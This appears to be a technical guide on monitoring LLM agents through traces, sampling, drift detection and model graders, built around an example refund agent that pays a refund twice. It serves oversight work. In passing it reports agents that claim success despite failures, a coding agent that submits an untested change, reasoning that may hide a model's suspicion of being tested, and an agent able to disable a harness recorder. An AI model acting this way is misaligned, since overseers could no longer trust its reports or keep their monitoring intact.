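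Default settings can hide the refund agent's timeout. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, instrumentation should not save instructions, messages, tool arguments or tool results unless the user asks for them. The conventions include a field for the type of error, with "timeout" as an example value, but a span must include it only if the operation ended in an error. If the refund agent's harness treats the word "timeout" as a normal result, the operation counts as a success and the error field stays empty. With default settings, the harness then records two successful calls to the refund tool, and the only remaining clue is that the first lasted exactly ten seconds.

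Before release, developers can make a stand-in payment tool time out once and check whether the timeout appears in the trace.

### IBM's lifecycle events

Spans record operations, but changes of state also matter in an agentic system, such as when a task begins waiting for confirmation. Moshkovich and colleagues at IBM argued in 2025 that OpenTelemetry's conventions concentrated too heavily on model calls. They proposed attaching an event to a span whenever an agent, task, tool, workflow or resource changes state. The changes are creation, update, start, end, suspension, abortion, failure and deletion. A span can have several events, and each may list the things it affects and any issues, graded as critical error, warning, information or debugging detail.

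For the refund agent, a developer could define "refund order 7731" as a task with its own identifier. When the timeout occurs, the harness would attach an event to span G marking the task as suspended, with the warning "payment unconfirmed". At span J, another event would mark the same task as started again. An engineer could then search all traces for tasks that started again while a payment was unconfirmed, without reading any prompts.

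Under the proposal, developers write these events by hand, so the events will mostly describe states that somebody already considered important. A developer who thinks to mark a payment as unconfirmed might also think to stop the agent from repeating it. Moshkovich and colleagues did not test whether traces with lifecycle events lead to better diagnoses than traces without them. OpenTelemetry has since added operations for planning and workflows, which cover part of the gap, but it records them as spans rather than as changes of state.

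### Recording inside the harness and at the system boundary

The instrumentation described so far runs inside the harness or the agent framework. Engineers can also record what passes between the agent and everything outside it. They can do this at a gateway, a program through which all requests to the model pass, or in the operating system, which handles every file, program and network connection on a machine. On Linux, a technique called eBPF lets engineers record this operating system activity without changing the agent's code. OpenTelemetry released version 1.0 of its eBPF instrumentation in 2026.

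| Position | What it records | What it misses | The double refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | Prompts, tool calls, memory and the order of steps | What happens inside a tool, and any code without instrumentation | The timeout and the repeated request, but not the first payment |
| Gateway | Requested and actual model, tokens, delays and, if allowed, the text | Local tools and memory, and calls that bypass the gateway | The word "timeout" in a prompt and the model's second request |
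| Operating system | Files, programs and network connections | The reason for an action, most encrypted content and activity on other machines | Two connections to the payment service, the first lasting ten seconds |

Wang, whose company sells a gateway, acknowledges that a gateway can't show planning, searches or tool use that take place inside the application. A recorder in the operating system catches many of these actions but doesn't connect them to the task. It might log that a program deleted a folder at 14:02, but an engineer would still have to work out which of several agents started the program and what that agent had read beforehand.

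The harness has the opposite weakness. If a coding agent runs a test script, the harness records the command and its output, but not the files that the script changes. In Wu's assistant system, an operating-system recorder could have logged the component's three failed searches for its file, even though the component's developers had not thought to report them. An operating-system recorder is also harder for an agent to interfere with, because an agent that can run code with the same permissions as its harness may be able to change or switch off a recorder in the harness.

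Most teams should start by recording in the harness, because it is the only place where they can connect an action to what the model had just read. Operating-system records are worth the extra work for agents that write and run code. They would add little for the refund agent, because the missing fact is on the payment company's computers.

### What the model's written reasoning adds

Many models write out some reasoning before they act, and the harness can save it if the provider returns it. Suppose the text at span I is "The payment timed out, so it failed, and I should try again." The model has probably misread the timeout, and a clearer error message might help. If the text is instead "The payment may have gone through, but the customer has waited long enough", a clearer message would probably change little, and a firm limit on repeated payments would be a better remedy. The action is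 the same in both cases, so the other fields would not distinguish them.

Engineers should still treat the reasoning as a clue, not a full account. The reasoning is itself model output, and the next action doesn't have to follow from it, as in the robot experiment described earlier. It can also leave things out, such as the model's suspicion that it is being tested. Some providers supply only a summary, so the record should state whether the text is a summary or the original.

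An engineer can check factual statements in the model's reasoning against the spans. If the model writes that it checked the order and found no refund, there should be a call to the order tool between G and J. The spans can't confirm a stated motive, so testing one requires an experiment, such as changing the wording of the timeout message and rerunning the step many times.

### Which traces to keep

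If each trace of the refund agent takes up 100 kilobytes, a day's 20,000 traces come to 2 gigabytes, and most companies could afford to keep them all. An agent that makes hundreds of model calls per task produces far more data, and its owners may have to choose which traces to keep.

The simplest choice is a random sample. If the shop keeps 5% of its traces, it stores 1,000 a day, which include one double refund every two days on average. On about 61% of days, the sample will contain none (e^−0.5 ≈ 0.61). The harness can select runs as they start, so it never has to collect the other 95%, but the selection then can't depend on whether a run goes wrong.

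The shop could instead wait until each run ends and keep the trace if it contains a tool error. If the payment tool pays but times out in 1 task of 500, as assumed earlier, this rule saves 40 traces a day for that fault, including all ten double refunds. That is twenty times as many double refunds as in the random sample, from a twenty-fifth as many traces. But if the harness logs the word "timeout" as a normal result instead of logging an error, the rule saves none of these traces. A rule that keeps every trace with two calls to the refund tool would still catch the double refunds, but someone would have to anticipate that fault.

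Combining the methods makes sense because a random sample can contain problems nobody has written a rule for. However, the combined collection does not reflect ordinary traffic. A quarter of the traces with a payment timeout contain a double refund, compared with 1 in 2,000 of all traces. The shop should therefore store each trace's probability of being kept, so that it can count a trace kept with a probability of 5% as 20 traces when estimating how common something is.

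### Temporary detail, retention and personal data

Moshkovich and colleagues suggest a compromise between full and minimal records, which they call enhanced monitoring. When errors or drift exceed a threshold, the system switches on detailed logging for a set period. This limits the amount of logging, but it can't recover details of runs that have already finished. It also wouldn't start automatically for the refund agent, because the rate of double refunds is steady.

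Detailed logging becomes useful once someone has noticed the problem another way. If a bookkeeper finds one double refund, a single day of detailed logging should capture about ten more. A day of logging would have an 87% chance of missing a fault that occurs once a week on average.

How long to keep traces depends on how long problems take to surface. Suppose the shop compares refunds with orders at the end of each 30-day month but deletes full traces after seven days. It would find about 300 double refunds and have full traces for only 70. The shop could compare its accounts weekly, or keep payment traces longer than others. Once the shop no longer needs the full text, it can keep just the times, versions and error types for long-term comparisons.

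For many agents, protecting personal data is a stronger reason than cost to record less. Prompts contain whatever customers write, and tool results may add addresses and purchase histories. OpenTelemetry describes three ways to handle this content. The default is not to save it. The second is to save it in the spans, which suits test systems or storage that meets the privacy rules. The third is to store it separately and put only a reference in the span. OpenTelemetry recommends this for live systems with large volumes or sensitive data, because the company can then let engineers see the timing of every run while restricting who may read customers' messages.

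A company that stores message content separately and samples its traces may unknowingly keep messages from runs whose traces it discarded. This can happen because OpenTelemetry recommends that instrumentation pass content to the upload code whether or not the trace is sampled. The upload code would have to follow the same sampling rule to prevent it.

Companies can also remove personal data before storing a trace. Groves (2026) points out in *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild* that spans in the standard format pass through the filters a company already has in its Collector. These filters can find card numbers and email addresses by their pattern, but they won't reliably recognise a customer's description of an illness. Filters can also remove evidence. If one replaces every order number with "removed", nobody can tell whether spans G and J record payments for the same kettle.

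A better method is to replace each order number with a code that is always the same for that order, so the two refunds would still carry matching codes. The shop should use a secret key to compute the codes, because order numbers are short and an outsider could otherwise compute the code for every possible number and look up the match. EU law still treats the data as personal as long as someone can trace them back to the customer, so the shop still needs a deletion date and limits on access. Wang advises settling these rules, including where the data may be sent, before switching on content recording.

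## Measuring how behaviour varies between runs and over time

A single trace shows what happened in one run. To learn whether the refund agent usually behaves that way, an engineer has to compare many traces and measure how much they differ.

### Distance between runs

Suppose the agent handles the request about the broken kettle three times.

- **Run A:** It reads the order, reads the policy, pays the refund and writes to the customer.
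- **Run B:** It reads the policy before the order, then continues as in run A.
- **Run C:** It proceeds as in run A but pays the refund twice.

An engineer can draw each run as a graph, with a node for every step and an arrow from each step to the next. The graph edit distance between two runs is the lowest total weight of the changes that turn one graph into the other. The engineer decides which changes to allow and how much weight each one has. Here, adding or removing a node or an arrow has a weight of 1, and node labels are fixed.

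Turning A into C takes four changes: adding a second refund node, removing the arrow from the refund to the message, and adding arrows from the first refund to the second and from the second to the message. Turning A into B also takes four: removing two arrows and adding two new ones. The distance between B and C is 6, so the average over the three pairs is (4 + 4 + 6)/3, or about 4.7.

By this measure, the double refund is no further from an ordinary run than a harmless change in the order of steps. Setting different penalties for different kinds of deviation would change the distances, but someone has to choose those penalties with harm in mind. *AgentLTL* (2026), which scores agents by how far their tool calls stray from a correct sequence, gives a penalty of 1 for an extra call and 0.5 for a call to the right tool with the wrong arguments. It therefore penalises refunding the wrong order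 half as much as reading the policy twice.

Costs, times and amounts of money are already numbers, so the engineer only needs to measure their spread. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean. It has no unit, so the engineer can compare the spread of times in seconds with the spread of amounts in euros. The durations below follow the timings in the trace of the double refund.

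| Quantity | Run A | Run B | Run C | Mean | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4.3 | 0.58 | 13% |
| Duration in seconds | 7.2 | 7.2 | 18.4 | 10.9 | 6.5 | 59% |
| Amount refunded | €40 | €40 | €80 | €53 | €23 | 43% |

Duration varies most, mainly because of the ten-second wait in run C. The last row, the amount refunded for one kettle, matters more because its coefficient should be exactly 0%, whereas some variation in the other two rows is normal.

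### IBM's calculator experiment

Moshkovich and colleagues measured this kind of variation in their agentic calculator, which ran on GPT-4o. They ran it five times on each of 50 examples, which included arithmetic expressions with at least ten operations and nested brackets, and word problems such as working out how many trees a volunteer planted. They then averaged the graph edit distance over each example's ten pairs of runs. The table shows the average coefficient of variation between runs of the same example.

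| | Arithmetic | Word problems |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0% | 19% |
| Flow | 63% | 64% |
| Model calls | 45% | 43% |
| Running time | 45% | 46% |
| Cost | 43% | 42% |

On arithmetic, the calculator was equally accurate each time it repeated a sum, but it took different routes to the answer. A test of the answers alone would have shown no variation. On word problems the answers varied too, though the routes varied barely more than on arithmetic. So in this system, the amount of variation in the routes did not indicate how much the answers would vary.

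The 63% is a coefficient of variation, apparently of the distances between runs, not the share of steps that differed. The three distances between the refund runs (4, 4 and 6) have a coefficient of 25%. If all three were 6, the runs would be further apart on average, but the coefficient would be 0%.

Five runs can also easily miss rare routes. If the calculator takes a route in one run out of ten, five runs will miss it 59% of the time. A detour by the calculator only adds time and model-call charges, but one extra step by an agent that makes payments can cost €40.

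### Which differences matter

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) examined whether variation between runs is linked to mistakes. Six models each did 19 office tasks ten times, with simulated tools that always gave the same reply to the same call. Consistency between runs, where 1 means identical, was 0.87 for the order of tool calls and 0.69 for their arguments. Agents got 90.2% of runs right where the order was more consistent and 61.2% where it was less so. Variation in the arguments had no clear link to accuracy, probably because much of it was in wording or date formats.

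The order of tool calls might therefore serve as an easily computed warning sign when nobody has graded the results. But the correlation was modest (0.32), and the method fails for the refund agent. To score the similarity of two runs, Yagubyan divides the number of edits needed to turn one list of tools into the other by the length of the longer list, then subtracts the result from 1. Compared with run A, the harmless run B scores 0.33 and the double refund in run C scores 0.75, so the harmless run looks far more suspicious. Yagubyan also found that 60% of first differences appeared in the first two steps, and suggests a monitor that checks only those. That monitor would miss the double refund, which first departs from run A at the fourth tool call.

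A more promising approach, proposed in *GraphACM* (2026), is to compare what agents do in the same situation instead of comparing whole runs. For the refund agent, an engineer would collect every run in which the model has just read the word "timeout" and look at its next action. With the figures assumed earlier, it repeats the payment in a quarter of those runs. This variation would barely show in an average over all runs, because only 1 run in 500 reaches this situation.

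### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A test suite that runs each task several times can report two very different success rates. If an agent succeeds on a task with probability p, and its runs are independent, then

- the chance of at least one success in k runs is 1 − (1 − p)^k;
- the chance of success in all k runs is p^k.

Pass@k is the probability that an agent succeeds in at least one of k attempts at a task, and pass^k is the probability that it succeeds in all k. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, introduced pass^k because customers need an agent that works every time.

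Suppose a refund agent succeeds 75% of the time in a test where the payment tool sends the money and then times out. In four runs, it has a 99.6% chance of succeeding at least once but a 32% chance of succeeding every time. The higher figure is useful for a programming agent whose user can test four attempts and keep one that works. It is of little use for payments, because a failed attempt has already sent the money.

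In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran models 20 times on each of 507 simulated business tasks, including refunds, bookings and insurance claims. A program checked the final state of the database after each run.

| Model | Average success in one run | Tasks with at least one success in 20 | Tasks with 20 successes in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 401 (79.1%) | 241 (47.5%) |
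| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 462 (91.1%) | 128 (25.2%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 360 (71.0%) | 231 (45.6%) |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 476 (93.9%) | 68 (13.4%) |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 look almost equally capable in a single run. But across repeated runs, Astra always succeeded on 231 tasks and always failed on 147, so developers could find most of its weaknesses with a few tests and avoid using it for those tasks. Kimi-K3's failures are much harder to predict because it succeeds at least some of the time on nearly every task. Some of the variation comes from the simulated customers, whose wording also changed between runs.

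The paper gives Kimi-K3 17.6% for success in all 20 runs, not 13.4%. It estimates p from the runs and raises that estimate to the power of k, which tends to overstate the result. For example, an agent that succeeds half the time has a 25% chance of succeeding twice in a row. After two test runs, the estimate of p is 0, 0.5 or 1, with chances of 25%, 50% and 25%, so the squared estimate averages 37.5%. *τ-bench* instead uses C(c, k)/C(n, k), where c is the number of successes in n runs and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. In the example, this formula gives 1 if both runs succeed and 0 otherwise, which averages to the correct 25%.

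Repeating tasks doesn't make up for having too few of them. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give the variance of an average success rate as

(τ² + w/N) / M,

where M is the number of tasks, N the number of runs per task, τ² the variance of p between tasks, and w the average of p(1 − p). More runs shrink only w/N, while more tasks shrink everything. In their simulation of 20 tasks with 20 runs each, the standard error was 7.3 percentage points. An analyst who mistook the 400 runs for 400 separate tasks would have reported 2.5. Even unlimited reruns of 20 such tasks would leave an error of about 6.5 points. A company with a fixed budget should therefore add tasks if it wants to know the average success rate. To tell an Astra from a Kimi-K3, it has to repeat them.

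### Scores for reliability

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) propose twelve metrics in four groups: consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failures, and safety. They tested 15 models released over 24 months, with five runs per task on two benchmarks. Accuracy rose steadily over that period, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Agents chose similar kinds of action in each run but varied the order, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

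That seems to conflict with Yagubyan, who found tool order fairly steady. But Yagubyan's tasks needed only a few calls, so there were fewer ways to reorder them. Rabanser and colleagues used a single harness for each benchmark, so another harness might have given different results.

An agent can score well on one of Rabanser and colleagues' metrics and still have a serious fault. The metric, outcome consistency, is (2p − 1)² for a task, where p is the agent's success rate. It is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three runs out of five. The refund agent, which fails once in 2,000 tasks, would score 0.998. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an average can similarly hide rare but severe failures.

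### From traces to a process model

Scores show only how much runs differ, but process mining can show where. Computer scientists developed it to reconstruct a company's workflows from its software logs.

The engineer first turns the traces into an event log, a table in which each row contains a run number, an activity and a time. A program then counts how often each activity directly follows each other one and draws the result as a map. If all of the refund agent's 20,000 daily tasks are refunds, the map shows these steps after a call to the refund tool:

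| Next step | Times a day |
|---|---|
| Write to the customer | 19,970 |
| Read the order again | 30 |
| Call the refund tool again | 10 |

An engineer can spot double refunds in the last row without having suspected them. But the fault accounts for only 0.05% of the steps from this point, and mining programs often hide rare steps to keep the map readable. Engineers looking for unexpected behaviour should turn these filters off, or at least read the list of steps they removed.

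In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) built maps of this kind from twelve public collections of agent traces. Each map had 7 to 43 states and took less than a second to build. Standard process-mining programs often produced "flower models", which allow almost any activity to follow any other and so reveal little. On one customer-service benchmark, a single map covered every step that four different models took. This suggests that the possible routes depend more on the harness than on the model, although models may still differ in how often they take each route.

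These maps are simple because each state represents only the latest activity, but this means they don't record whether the agent has already paid. If the agent paid, read the order and the policy again, and then paid a second time, each step would match one already on the map. To catch this, the engineer could give the second payment for an order its own name in the event log.

### Specified and accidental variation

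Fournier, Limonad and David (2025), in *Agentic AI Process Observability*, added a way to judge whether a split between runs is intentional. They ran a small three-agent calculator 290 times on the expression 1 + 2 − 3 × 4 / 5. A manager was supposed to delegate the work, a decomposer to break up the expression, and a calculator agent to use the arithmetic tools.

One map, based on the order and frequency of events, showed the calculator agent calling a tool for brackets, although the sum contained none. The model had sometimes added its own brackets. A second map used the timing of events to infer which calls depended on which others. It showed the manager doing arithmetic itself in most runs instead of delegating it.

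The researchers distinguish between decision points, where the developer specified a choice, and variation points, where runs diverge because the instructions left something open. To classify a split, they describe it in a sentence, such as "after the calculator agent divides, either the calculator agent or the manager adds". They then ask a language model to look for a matching instruction in the program's text, and treat a match as a sign of a decision point.

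The model found an instruction about the order of operations and concluded that it implied the split. This was only partly right, because the instruction puts addition after division but doesn't specify which agent should do the addition. In its answer, the model noted this gap but still counted the instruction as a match. The researchers gave the manager an empty list of tools to stop it from doing arithmetic, but it still called some. It stopped only after they had also tightened the wording of its instructions and of the task.

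The method helps find gaps in instructions, but behaviour that matches the instructions isn't necessarily right. If the refund agent's prompt said "retry failed calls", the double refund would count as specified.

Fournier and colleagues also calculated how many runs they needed. To estimate the share p of runs that take a branch to within a margin E, with 95% confidence, the number of runs that reach the split has to be about

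n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / E².

Estimating the study's split to within 5 percentage points required 157 runs to reach it, but only 122 had. Finding a branch taken in 1% of runs would have required about 300 runs. For the refund agent, the split after a timeout has p = 0.25, so the same margin requires 288 timeouts, or about a week of traffic. The study covers one toy system, one sum and one model, so it demonstrates the method but doesn't show how well it works on larger systems.

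### Detecting drift

Drift is a change over time in a system's behaviour, its inputs or its surroundings. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed by the second test.

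The engineer needs a baseline, a period whose behaviour the company has examined and accepts, because a drift detector treats whatever the baseline contains as normal. The engineer then compares two samples from the same unchanged system, which Kaplan calls a null test. Any difference between them is noise, and only larger differences are worth an alarm.

Suppose the shop counts double refunds each day. With an average of 10, chance alone produces 19 or more on 0.7% of days, so 19 is a reasonable threshold for an alarm. If payment timeouts double and the average rises to 20, the count reaches the threshold on 62% of days, and the shop will probably notice within two days. A rise to 13 is harder to spot, because the count reaches 19 on only 7% of days. Over a week, however, 13 a day adds up to 91 instead of 70, about 2.5 standard deviations above normal. Comparing longer periods therefore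 reveals smaller changes, but the shop has to wait longer for each result.

A change-point test avoids choosing a fixed window. One common version, the cumulative sum, adds up the excess over a reference value:

S(today) = max(0, S(yesterday) + count − 14).

On ordinary days the sum stays at or near zero. If the counts rise to 18, 17 and 18 over three days, the sum climbs to 4, 7 and 11. With a threshold of 10, the alarm goes off on the third day, although no single day reached 19. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the general rule, which is to set the threshold from the baseline to limit false alarms and accept that a higher threshold delays the warning.

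Little is known about how soon agents drift in practice. *Agent Drift* (2026) gives a median of 73 interactions before drift becomes detectable, but this figure comes from a simulation and is weak evidence about live systems.

### False alarms from many metrics

A company may watch a hundred metrics at once. If each has a 1% chance of a false alarm per day and they vary independently, the chance of at least one false alarm on any given day is 63% (1 − 0.99^100), and engineers soon stop reading the alarms.

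The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of metrics. Each metric may then raise a false alarm on only 0.01% of days. For double refunds, the daily threshold rises from 19 to 25, and the chance of noticing a doubled rate on a given day falls from 62% to 16%.

Combining all the measures into one score would also reduce false alarms, but it can hide real changes. In a preliminary run by Kaplan, an overall score across seven kinds of behaviour didn't change, although two of them had clearly shifted. Kaplan had caused the drift deliberately by training two small open models on harmful advice, so the experiment doesn't measure how often models drift.

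It also showed that the effect of harmful training examples can depend on whether a model reasons before answering. With reasoning on, one model's answers looked unchanged even when three-quarters of its training examples were harmful, but with reasoning off they grew steadily worse as the harmful share increased. A company that sometimes switches reasoning off to save money therefore needs a baseline for each setting.

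For most agents, it makes sense to choose a few metrics in advance that track real harm, such as refunds per order, and give those sensitive thresholds. The others can have less sensitive thresholds or raise an alarm only if the change persists into the next window. Metrics tend to move together. For example, a slow payment service increases running time, model calls and cost at once, so three alarms may have one cause.

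When an alarm goes off, splitting the metric into its parts helps show what changed. Suppose double refunds have risen from 10 to 20 a day. If timeouts have also doubled, from 40 to 80, the payment service has become slower and the agent behaves as before. If there are still 40 timeouts, the agent now repeats the refund after half of them instead of a quarter, and the engineer should look for a change in the model, the prompt or the memory.

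## Finding unexpected behaviour in large collections of traces

A daily count of double refunds can reveal drift, but only after an engineer has noticed the fault among 20,000 traces a day and decided to count it. Reading every trace, at two minutes each, would take 667 hours, a full day's work for 83 people. Programs therefore have to do most of the reading, and the best method depends on how much the engineer already knows about the fault.

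### Fixed rules and thresholds

If someone can describe a fault using recorded fields, a rule is the most exact way to find it and takes the least effort. For example, a rule that flags any order whose refunds total more than its price takes a few lines of code. With complete payment records, it catches all ten double refunds a day and hardly anything else. A threshold is a rule about a single number, such as one that flags every refund tool call that lasts ten seconds or more.

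The rule about refunds and prices follows from what the shop wants, so engineers can write it without foreseeing a timeout. They can write similar rules, such as "one payment per booking", for other actions with outside effects. These rules should come first, but they don't help with faults that no field in the trace records, such as misleading advice to a customer.

Rules can also give false results when the same setting can be written in two ways. *TraceDance* (2026), which describes a system for building tests out of real traces, gives an example from a software installation. An error message mentioned the setting "user = true", and a rule checked whether the agent's next call contained it. The agent had written "-user" instead, so the rule wrongly reported a missing setting. The rule still narrowed the search. A language model then reviewed a condensed trace and found a different problem: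 the agent had tried none of the three fixes that the error message suggested.

### Two lists of failure types: MAST and TRAIL

Engineers can use a model grader, a language model that judges or labels traces, to find faults that are hard to describe with a rule. They give the grader a list of failure types and ask which ones a trace contains.

MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, is a list of 14 types that researchers drew up in 2025 by reading traces of multi-agent systems. The types fall into three groups: problems with the specification, such as disobeying the task; misalignment between agents, such as withholding information; and failures to check the work or stop at the right time. Three annotators independently labelled 15 traces and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa corrects agreement for chance:

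κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of cases on which the annotators agree and p_e the share on which they would agree by chance. The correction matters for rare faults. Two graders who each flag a random 1% of traces agree on 98% of them, but their kappa is 0. A kappa of 0.88 is high, although 15 traces provide little evidence about the rarer types.

MAST's developers counted a run as a failure if the system did not meet its task's objectives. Engineers who apply MAST's list only to failed runs would miss faults in runs that end with the right answer, as many of the IBM calculator's runs did.

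A list of failure types also depends on which systems its developers studied. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that keep information private from each other. Some of its failure types, such as "undiscovered capability", have no counterpart in MAST. Three MAST types don't arise in these systems because they require a shared process. One of them is "step repetition", the MAST type closest to the double refund.

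*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) combines a longer list of 21 error types with 148 labelled traces. The types cover errors in reasoning, in planning and coordination, and in running the system, such as a missing access key. Some traces come from a team of agents answering research questions (the GAIA part), and others from a single agent repairing software (the SWE-bench part). Four annotators with software engineering experience marked 841 errors. Labelling and checking took about two hours per trace.

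TRAIL reports agreement as a revision rate, with reviewers changing the labels of 5% to 6% of the spans they checked. This rate isn't comparable to a kappa. The reviewers started from existing labels, and about 70% of the spans in the collection contain no error, so many decisions were probably easy.

*Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) found inconsistencies in these labels. In one trace, an agent repeatedly called a page-scrolling tool with invalid arguments. The annotators blamed the tool call in two steps and the model call in the next two, although the mistake was the same. Some types also overlap, since "goal deviation" and "instruction non-compliance" can both describe an agent that does something other than its task. Even a perfect grader would therefore score below 100% against these labels.

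The double refund would also get a different label in each list, as a repeated step in MAST and probably as a misinterpreted tool output in TRAIL. The MAST label would equally fit a harmless second read of the order record, so an engineer still has to judge the harm separately.

### How well current models apply TRAIL

The table shows two scores for each part of TRAIL. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of reported errors that are real and R is the share of real errors that the grader reports. The joint score also requires the grader to name the right span.

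| Grader | Type of error (F1): GAIA / SWE-bench | Type and span: GAIA / SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, whole trace at once (2025) | 0.39 / 0.15 | 0.18 / 0.05 |
| GPT-5.4, whole trace at once (May 2026) | 0.43 / 0.50 | 0.15 / 0.01 |
| GPT-5.4, span by span (May 2026) | 0.55 / 0.70 | 0.62 / 0.64 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, whole trace at once (October 2026) | 0.46 / 0.47 | 0.22 / 0.04 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with checked evidence (October 2026) | 0.53 / 0.68 | 0.44 / 0.10 |

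Madvil and colleagues produced both GPT-5.4 results. In their span-by-span method, GPT-5.4 judges each model call and tool call separately. Other checks look at the whole run for patterns such as repeated calls, and another model maps the findings to TRAIL's types. When GPT-5.4 was given the whole trace at once, 6% of the GAIA traces and 23% of the SWE-bench traces were too long for it, and the researchers left these out of its score.

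The GPT-5.6 results come from *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's tool, Sauron, one model searches the trace and proposes claims, such as "the lookup returned $200". A separate check compares each claim with the passage it cites, and would reject this one if the passage showed $250. A verdict counts only if claims that passed this check support it.

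The joint scores from these two studies aren't comparable. Madvil and colleagues measured the share of reported errors that matched an annotation, while Sanayei and colleagues measured the share of annotated errors that the grader found. A grader that reports only the clearest errors does well on the first measure, and one that reports many errors does well on the second. Both teams were also testing their own tools.

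On GAIA, newer models given the whole trace improved F1 only modestly, and changing the method helped more. Sauron running on GPT-5.6 Terra beat GPT-5.6 Sol's whole-trace grading on every measure, at half the cost. But the best F1 is only 0.70. A grader with that score might miss 30% of errors and be wrong in 30% of its reports. This is good enough to suggest where an engineer should look, but not to count failures of each type.

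### Common errors of model graders

Sanayei and colleagues also planted faults to see which ones graders miss. They made 637 pairs of traces from a simulated personal assistant. Each pair has a run with a fault and a clean run of the same episode. All the graders below used GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Grader | Faulty runs flagged | Clean runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Autorubric, reading only the agent's response | 51% | 68% |
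| Autorubric, with the full trace | 84% | 13% |
| Gandalf, inspecting the final files and data | 52% | 43% |
| Gandalf, with the full trace as well | 74% | 7% |
| Sauron | 97% | 2% |

The grader that saw only the agent's response did worse than chance, probably because agents often report success even when something has gone wrong. Access to the trace helped a lot, but a grader can still miss evidence or accept a claim that the trace doesn't support.

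Graders can also apply their instructions too literally. In a separate test on 2,586 requirements with human labels, Sauron's labels differed from the annotators' in 65 cases. In 48 of these, Sauron had applied the requirement more strictly than the annotators had, and only three disagreements concerned the evidence. The wording of the question therefore deserves as much care as the choice of model.

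It is less clear whether graders need to split traces. When Sanayei and colleagues gave Sauron the whole trace instead of letting it search for passages, its F1 rose by 0.01, but its cost tripled. Splitting probably matters most for long traces, which may explain why this result seems to contradict Madvil and colleagues. The assistant's runs were short, with a median of 53 recorded events, whereas TRAIL's traces average several hundred thousand tokens.

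Cost limits all of these methods. Sauron cost $0.21 per trace in the planted-fault test. At that price, checking all the refund agent's traces would cost $4,200 a day, while the double refunds cost the shop €400.

### ACT·ONOMY, a codebook for ordinary behaviour

Unexpected behaviour isn't always a failure, so a list of failures can't describe all of it. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces ACT·ONOMY, a codebook for describing anything an agent does. It has 10 actions, such as planning, retrieval, evaluating and executing, which are divided into 46 sub-actions and 120 finer categories.

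The codebook is based on 565 sentences about agents' behaviour from 20 research papers. A language model suggested a label for each sentence, and six researchers accepted, changed or discarded the suggestions. Papers tend to describe what agents are designed to do, so the codebook may lack categories for low-level behaviour that shows up only in traces.

A program applies the codebook in six steps:

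1. It divides the trace into turns, each with an observation, a thought and an action.
2. It picks out the passages that indicate a behaviour.
3. It labels each passage with an action, a sub-action and a fine category, or proposes a new label if none fits.
4. For ambiguous passages, it consults a library of difficult cases that people have already decided.
5. It counts the labels, divides the run into phases and summarises each phase.
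6. It compiles a profile in which every label comes with the quotation behind it.

In one run of a coding agent, the labels showed a questionable sequence. The agent concluded that its change had worked, noted that it should test the change, found that it couldn't, and submitted it anyway. Gao and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 32 other runs. It occurred in 4 of 16 unsuccessful runs and 1 of 16 successful ones. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about a third of the time, so the pattern is worth following up but isn't yet a reliable warning sign.

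For the refund agent, an engineer could search for two "executing" labels in a row, with no "retrieval" or "evaluating" between them. The search wouldn't need to mention payments, and it would probably find the double refunds along with many harmless runs.

How far to trust the labels depends on how fine they are. The table gives kappas for labels on traces.

| Comparison | Actions | Sub-actions | Finest categories |
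|---|---|---|---|
| Two people, 90 quotations | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| A person and each of three models, 36 quotations | 0.66–0.79 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.27–0.33 |
| Three models with each other, 523 passages | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

People and models agree well on the ten actions, so engineers can use these actions to compare agents. At the finest level, the models agree with each other far more than people agree with each other or with the models. The samples differ, and the last row includes only passages that all three models had picked out, which may raise its figures. High agreement between models is not evidence that their labels are right, because similar training may lead them to label passages in similar ways.

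### Searching without a list

If nobody knows what to look for, a program can group traces, summarise them or look for unusual ones.

Clustering starts with embeddings, lists of numbers that a model computes from texts so that similar texts get similar numbers. A program groups traces with similar numbers, and a person or a model reads a few from each group and names the group. This works well for unexpected behaviour that happens often. If 300 customers a day asked the refund agent to change a delivery address, which it has no tool for, their traces would probably form a group. But the ten double refunds read almost the same as other refunds for broken goods and would be grouped with thousands of them. Clustering the traces by their sequence of actions instead of their text would give the double refunds a better chance of standing out.

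Summaries make traces shorter, but they can leave out the fault. If an agent refunds a customer twice, for example, the summary might say only that it "checked the order, refunded the customer and confirmed the refund". Instructing the summariser to list every action with an outside effect, including amounts, would preserve the evidence. *TraceSIR* (2026) describes a system in which one agent condenses each trace, another analyses it and a third writes a report across cases. The report is designed for a moderate number of cases, and according to the paper, very large collections may need further levels of aggregation.

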